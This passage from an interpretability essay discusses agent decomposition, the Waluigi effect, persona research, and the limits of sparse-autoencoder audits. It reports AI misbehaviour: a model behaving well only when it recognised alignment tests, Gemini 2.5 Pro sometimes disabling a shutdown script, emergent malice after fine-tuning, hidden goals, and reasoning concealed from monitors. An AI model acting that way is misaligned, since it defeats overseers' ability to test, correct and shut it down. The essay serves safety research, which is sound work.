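A second rule combines probabilities instead of preferences. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent by the positive probability it gives to each of a finite set of outcomes. They treat these probabilities as the agent's aims as well as its expectations, so an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. This choice reflects how developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of the actual next token. The outcomes can be a language model's possible next tokens, in which case the theory describes a single step of text generation.

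Members with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on combine by *logarithmic pooling*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the outcome probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to averaging the members' utilities.

Consider an agent that gives three outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It is the equal-weight pool of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.391, 0.422, 0.188). To check this, multiply the two members' probabilities for each outcome and take the square root:

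√(0.6 × 0.391) ≈ 0.484, √(0.2 × 0.422) ≈ 0.290, √(0.2 × 0.188) ≈ 0.194

These add up to 0.968, and dividing each by that total gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We can choose almost any distribution Q for the first member, and a second member proportional to P²/Q will make the pool equal P. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that every such agent divides into any number of different members. Each member divides in the same way, so there are no simple agents under this rule.

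It would be a mistake to call these agents gunk, though, because being a member of a pool is not the same as being a part of it. The agent we started with, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), has (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as a member, but (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is itself the equal-weight pool of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.684, 0.127, 0.190). Each is therefore a member of the other, and two different things can't be parts of each other. In fact, any agent can be a member of any other. Pooling adds logarithms and, like adding vectors, doesn't by itself show what is an ingredient of what.

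### Members who gain from belonging

Lee and colleagues also consider a stricter kind of group, in which no member loses by joining. A member's gain is its average utility when outcomes follow the group's probabilities, minus its average utility when they follow its own:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

In the example, the first member's average utility falls from −0.950 to −1.060, a loss of 0.110, and the second member loses 0.019. Every other division of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into different agents also leaves at least one member worse off. The members' log-probabilities must average to those of the whole, apart from a constant, so at least one member must favour the likelier outcomes at least as strongly as the whole does. For this agent, any such member loses unless it is an exact copy of the whole. The added condition therefore makes this agent simple, though it could otherwise be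 divided forever.

Some agents still divide. Pooling (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) and (0.88, 0.02, 0.10) equally gives about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046), and each member gains 0.018. Pooling raises the probability of the outcome both members favour and lowers the combined probability of the two outcomes on which they differ.

Different agents can form a group in which someone gains and nobody loses, but only when there are at least three outcomes and the group uses logarithmic pooling. A plain average of the members' probabilities never works, because it is less certain than its members are on average. Members that are almost copies of the whole can't all gain, and some sets of agents are incompatible whatever their weights, such as agents that are each nearly certain of a different outcome. If an agent does divide with a gain for every member, so does every sufficiently similar agent.

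The condition does not carry over from one level to the next. Replacing a member with sub-members that pool to it leaves the whole unchanged, but a sub-member can lose even when the member gains. This happens, for instance, if the sub-member assigns almost no probability to something to which the whole assigns a fairly high probability. Lee and colleagues leave open when a member can divide again without harming any agent.

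The condition probably doesn't tell us what an agent's parts are. People are often members of committees that make them worse off. The measure of welfare is also strange for anything that only makes predictions, since a forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. The condition is more plausible as a test of whether a group would stay together.

The number of agents in the agent with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) therefore depends on the rule for combining them. This agent ranks the outcomes completely, so under the committee rule it is simple if members can't be indifferent and has two members if they can. Pooling divides it without end, but requiring that no member lose makes it simple.

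### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. They call the helpful persona Luigi and its hostile counterpart Waluigi. Suppose a model's probabilities are a pool, and someone increases Luigi's weight while the pool as a whole barely changes. To cancel the increase, either members that agree with Luigi must lose weight or members that oppose it must gain weight. If the members that agree with Luigi don't lose weight, Waluigi's weight has to rise.

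The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the whole barely changes. That assumption has some basis, because developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour during fine-tuning. But they fine-tune a model to change what it does, and if the change is large enough, the conclusion no longer follows. According to a further theorem, for a given small amount of change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

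Neither theorem shows that a language model contains such members. Lee and colleagues explain that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of the probability model, which need not match any circuit or persona in a network. The same probabilities can be divided in infinitely many ways, so preferring one division would require evidence from inside the network.

### Are personas parts of an agent?

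Some of the best-known evidence for units of this size comes from fine-tuning. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, became broadly malicious in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found directions in activation space, called *persona vectors*, that correspond to such traits. If many traits change together, a persona may be a real unit of some kind.

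A persona could be an agent without being part of a larger one. Beckmann and Butlin ask which thing associated with a language model would count as a single mind, if any does. Their main candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. The model as a whole is a weaker candidate, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. If the personas are agents and the model is not, then dividing the model into personas does not divide an agent into smaller agents. Personas also tend to take turns, unlike the members of a group agent such as a committee, who act at the same time.

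They are not fully separate either. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant, the default persona of a chat model, in Gemma-3-4B. They compared its replies with replies in four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories about characters. At each of three layers, they selected between 108 and 225 sparse autoencoder latents that distinguished these settings and had consistent effects when strengthened or suppressed. The roles shared 30, 44 and 24 of these latents with the Assistant at the three layers, while the stories shared 1, 7 and 4. Strengthening any of three early latents could bring the Assistant back even after the model had begun replying in a role.

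The roles therefore look more like additions to the Assistant than like independent agents. The counts probably understate the overlap, because the researchers discarded latents that were about equally active in every setting. The shared latents aren't necessarily an agent inside the role, since a set of common habits need not have goals. Even the Assistant may not have one fixed representation. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), its representation varies with the language of the conversation.

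Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the weights. They ran a model on examples of a persona, scored each weight by its size and by how active its input was, and removed the weights with the lowest scores. On a test of power-seeking answers, the best version of this method made Llama-2-13B match the intended persona 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% for a written instruction and 64.0% for fine-tuning. For opposite personality types, such as introvert and extrovert, the sets of weights kept differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, and some types never separated. Because the subnetworks overlap so much, the experiment shows that a small change in the weights can alter a model's manner, but it doesn't show that the model contains separate agents.

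Personas would be better candidates for committee members if several were active at once. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) tested eight personas, including an "interpreter", in four open models reasoning through exam questions. For each paragraph of reasoning, the study compared the persona apparent in the text with the ranking of personas in the model's activations. The two agreed more often than chance in all four models, but only two models' activations did better than a ranking based on how common each persona was. Even close agreement might reflect styles of reasoning rather than goals. A committee member keeps its goal when the others overrule it, so stronger evidence would be a persona that measurably works against the one controlling the output, with the opposition ending when researchers remove that persona.

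## What would interpretability gain from finding the simples, and what can it do without them?

A researcher could remove a persona from a network and measure what changes without knowing whether the persona has smaller parts. Some aims of interpretability require more than this kind of test. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists several hoped-for gains from decomposing a whole model into units: predicting what it will do in new situations, changing its goals safely and auditing it with high confidence. These gains depend on different properties of the units, and few require the units to be indivisible.

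### Searching a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a network will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. Ordinary testing can't establish this because nobody can try every input. If researchers had a list of all the network's features, they could search it instead, an approach called *enumerative safety*.

The approach needs a complete list, but the list doesn't have to be unique, and its entries don't have to be simples. Reducing everything to simples could even make the search harder. Suppose a network has a feature for fraudulent emails, whose parts by content are "email", "bank", "urgent" and "password". A list of simples would contain those four, which an honest assistant also needs, but not the fraud feature itself. Someone would have to search for that feature among combinations of simples, and 1,000 simples have about 41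 billion combinations of four.

Finding a feature for deception would not prove much. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour as well. They thought it might be more useful to claim that deception features play no part in certain circuits. That claim is about the connections between features, which a list of units leaves out.

A small example shows how much can depend on the connections. Suppose an agent handles a company's documents. Let p be 1 if a document is private and 0 if it is public, let o be 1 if the recipient is outside the company and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the agent sends the document. Two networks might compute s as follows:

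Network A: s = ReLU(o − p)

Network B: s = ReLU(o + p − 1)

Network A sends outsiders only the public documents, and Network B sends them only the private ones. Both networks have the same three features. None of the features is harmful, and a safe network needs all of them. An auditor with a perfect inventory of features could not tell the networks apart without also looking at the weights.

### Comparisons, explanations and edits

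Comparing two models unit by unit requires uniqueness. Suppose a developer trains one sparse autoencoder on a model before fine-tuning and another afterwards, and treats any new latents as signs of what the model has learned. At the 42% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found between random seeds, about 19,000 of 33,000 latents would look new even if the fine-tuning had changed nothing. The developer can avoid much of this problem by using one dictionary for both models. The units may still be arbitrary, but they are the same for both models. Completeness matters only if the developer wants to claim to have found every difference.

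People would also like the contributions of a few units to add up to a whole behaviour. Activations do add up this way, apart from the reconstruction error, but behaviour often doesn't, even when the units are the right ones. If Network B has a private document and an outside recipient, s is 1. Setting p to 0 lowers s by 1, and so does setting o to 0, so the two contributions total 2, twice the actual output.

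Redundancy has the opposite effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced a motor region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered because the other hemisphere could restore it. When they silenced the region in both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Anyone who silenced the hemispheres separately and added up the lasting effects would conclude that neither mattered much. Similarly, later components of a language model can partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

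An explanation that adds up units' contributions to a behaviour therefore needs a complete set of units that don't duplicate one another or interact in producing it. Showing that each unit is indivisible would not establish this. If the contributions are supposed to be facts about the network, it also matters that the division is unique, because a total can be divided in many ways.

Edits need a unit that does a causal job, but predicting their side effects takes more. Suppose w is a direction of length 1 and we remove it from an activation h:

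h′ = h − (w·h)w

Removing a feature with unit direction w from an activation h changes the reading for any other direction v by −(w·h)(w·v). If the feature had strength 2 and overlapped with v by 0.1, the reading for v falls by 0.2. To predict every side effect, we would need to know all the directions that later layers use and what those layers do with them. A partial account can still help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes an early result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model. Bushnaq and colleagues did not have a complete set of mechanisms, but they made several attention heads attend less to recent words by removing a single query subcomponent.

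### Why a failed search does not prove absence

If researchers search a dictionary for a dangerous feature and don't find it, the feature might be too rare to have appeared in their data. If it is never active in N randomly chosen inputs, they can be 95% confident only that it is active on fewer than about 3/N of all such inputs. After 100 million inputs, the limit is 3 in 100 million, so in a model that answers a billion requests a day, the feature could still be active about 30 times a day. Real requests also differ from the researchers' data, so a feature that responds to one secret phrase might not appear until somebody types it.

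*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the original reasons for studying networks this way was to predict harmful behaviour before it appeared in use. A dictionary is most likely to lack the features that matter only in unfamiliar situations. A larger dictionary may not help much, since in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million latents captured only about 3 million features.

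In 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn compared the features that existing methods could not find to *dark matter*. Researchers also use the phrase for an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may not be the same thing. Later that year, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark reported that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of this error. They found that larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same texts as smaller ones, which suggests that a shortage of latents is not the only cause.

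A dictionary could have a very small average error and still miss a dangerous feature. If a feature made up the whole activation on one input in a million, a dictionary that lacked it could still explain 99.9999% of the variance.

In practice the error has been far from small. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The usual way of reporting the damage conceals this. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0, deleting the layer's activations raises it to 12, and replacing them with an autoencoder's reconstructions raises it to 2.2. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 98% of the loss. But suppose also that more compute brings the loss down towards 1.7, with the excess over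 1.7 proportional to compute to the power −0.15. The increase from 2.0 to 2.2 is then equivalent to dividing the training compute by

(0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15) ≈ 30

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed in a reply to Bushnaq but pointed out that finding the right curve for a given model is hard.

A failed search still provides evidence if we know how often such searches succeed. We can estimate that rate by planting something and searching for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. If a method finds nine out of ten planted goals, its failure to find one in a new model is fairly good evidence that the model has no goal of that kind. But a goal that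 arises during ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one.

### Working without an inventory

Leask and colleagues advise researchers who use sparse autoencoders to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. The base64 latents show that this can work without knowing whether a latent divides further. The single broad latent from the small dictionary is enough to flag texts containing encoded data, while explaining why the model predicts a letter next rather than a digit requires the narrower latents from the larger dictionary.

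Researchers can also study one concept and ignore the rest. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. The DeepMind team recounts that when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure is uncertain because the subtraction only partly solved the problem. The direction could still have been useful if it were a compound of a hundred features, and the team did not need a list of the model's other features. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this task, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions.

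Reading a concept from activations with a probe is less informative because it doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The DeepMind team expected probes built from a few autoencoder latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly didn't.

If individual directions are unstable, a whole subspace can serve as the unit. Suppose one training run describes a plane by the standard axes, and another describes it by axes turned through 45 degrees. Each axis in one run has a similarity of only 0.71 to its best counterpart in the other. But consider the matrix

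P = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ

where w₁ and w₂ are the two axes. Both runs give the same P, because P projects any activation onto the plane and doesn't depend on which perpendicular axes describe it. A researcher could use P to compare the runs, or remove everything in the plane by replacing h with h − Ph. This would suit the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, whose subspace hardly changed between runs.

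One can also state a grain and limit the error at that grain. Divide a circle of radius 1 into 24 equal arcs and replace every point with the midpoint of its arc. No point moves by more than

2 sin(π/48) ≈ 0.131

so no reading along a direction of length 1 changes by more than 0.131. With 48 arcs the limit is 0.065. These limits hold for every point on the circle, and they would hold whether or not the circle had smallest arcs.

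Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the behaviour of a language model, but researchers can measure the average error at a given grain. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed a text, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect modest. If the loss had started at 2.0, though, the curve used earlier would make this rise equivalent to cutting the training compute by about two-thirds. The error could also be much larger in the worst case than on average, as it was when Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to choose which subcomponents to remove.

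### Do researchers still need the true units?

Barez and colleagues distinguish *ambitious interpretability*, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, from *pragmatic interpretability*, which aims to make progress on particular safety tasks. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have the most reason to look for true units, and some of them have become more optimistic.

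Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the network's own neurons are the building blocks and that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same data and network size. He estimates that about 90% of the cases examined in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main function and 7% had two related functions. Tigges and colleagues provide some support. They found that a language model given a short description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

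If Cammarata is right, neurons give researchers a set of units that doesn't depend on a dictionary or a random seed. But those neurons would not stand for indivisible concepts. He reports that a smaller network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. How finely neurons divide concepts would then depend on the size of the network, much as it depends on the size of the dictionary for latents. He also accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but doubts that much in interpretability depends on settling that question. He cares more about why things share a neuron, so his search for true units loses very little if those units are divisible.

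The DeepMind team has moved in the other direction. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that improving their reconstructions had taught it little, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant in practice. It now recommends choosing a task that would show real progress and trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team diagnosed the problem without needing to examine any internal units. It read the model's written reasoning and found confusion in it about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

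The team is arguing about how to spend research time, and doesn't claim that true units are impossible or that nobody should look for them. One commenter objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a known use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around one. The team had already accepted in its post that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thinks too many do so now. A more specific worry is that researchers have to choose a task in advance, while enumerative safety appealed because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of. The team partly answers this worry by still recommending autoencoders for discovering unexpected things, which even an incomplete dictionary can help with.

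Others doubt that the evidence could single out one set of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* calls the features of sparse autoencoders *underdetermined* as mechanisms, meaning the data fit more than one decomposition. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. The right units may not be the smallest ones. In some circuits, for example, the algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carry it out.

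New interventions might still settle the choice between decompositions, as they could for the colour and type of a chess piece. But if two decompositions gave the same predictions for every possible intervention, a safety researcher would probably lose nothing by picking either one. The instability of autoencoders doesn't by itself show which of these cases we are in.

Anthropic, where much of the work on dictionaries began, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to describing models at different levels of abstraction and to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly practical. The team has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including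 attacks on real computer systems, and it worries that models' written reasoning will show less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. These reasons would justify the change even if a complete list of simples existed but would take decades to find.
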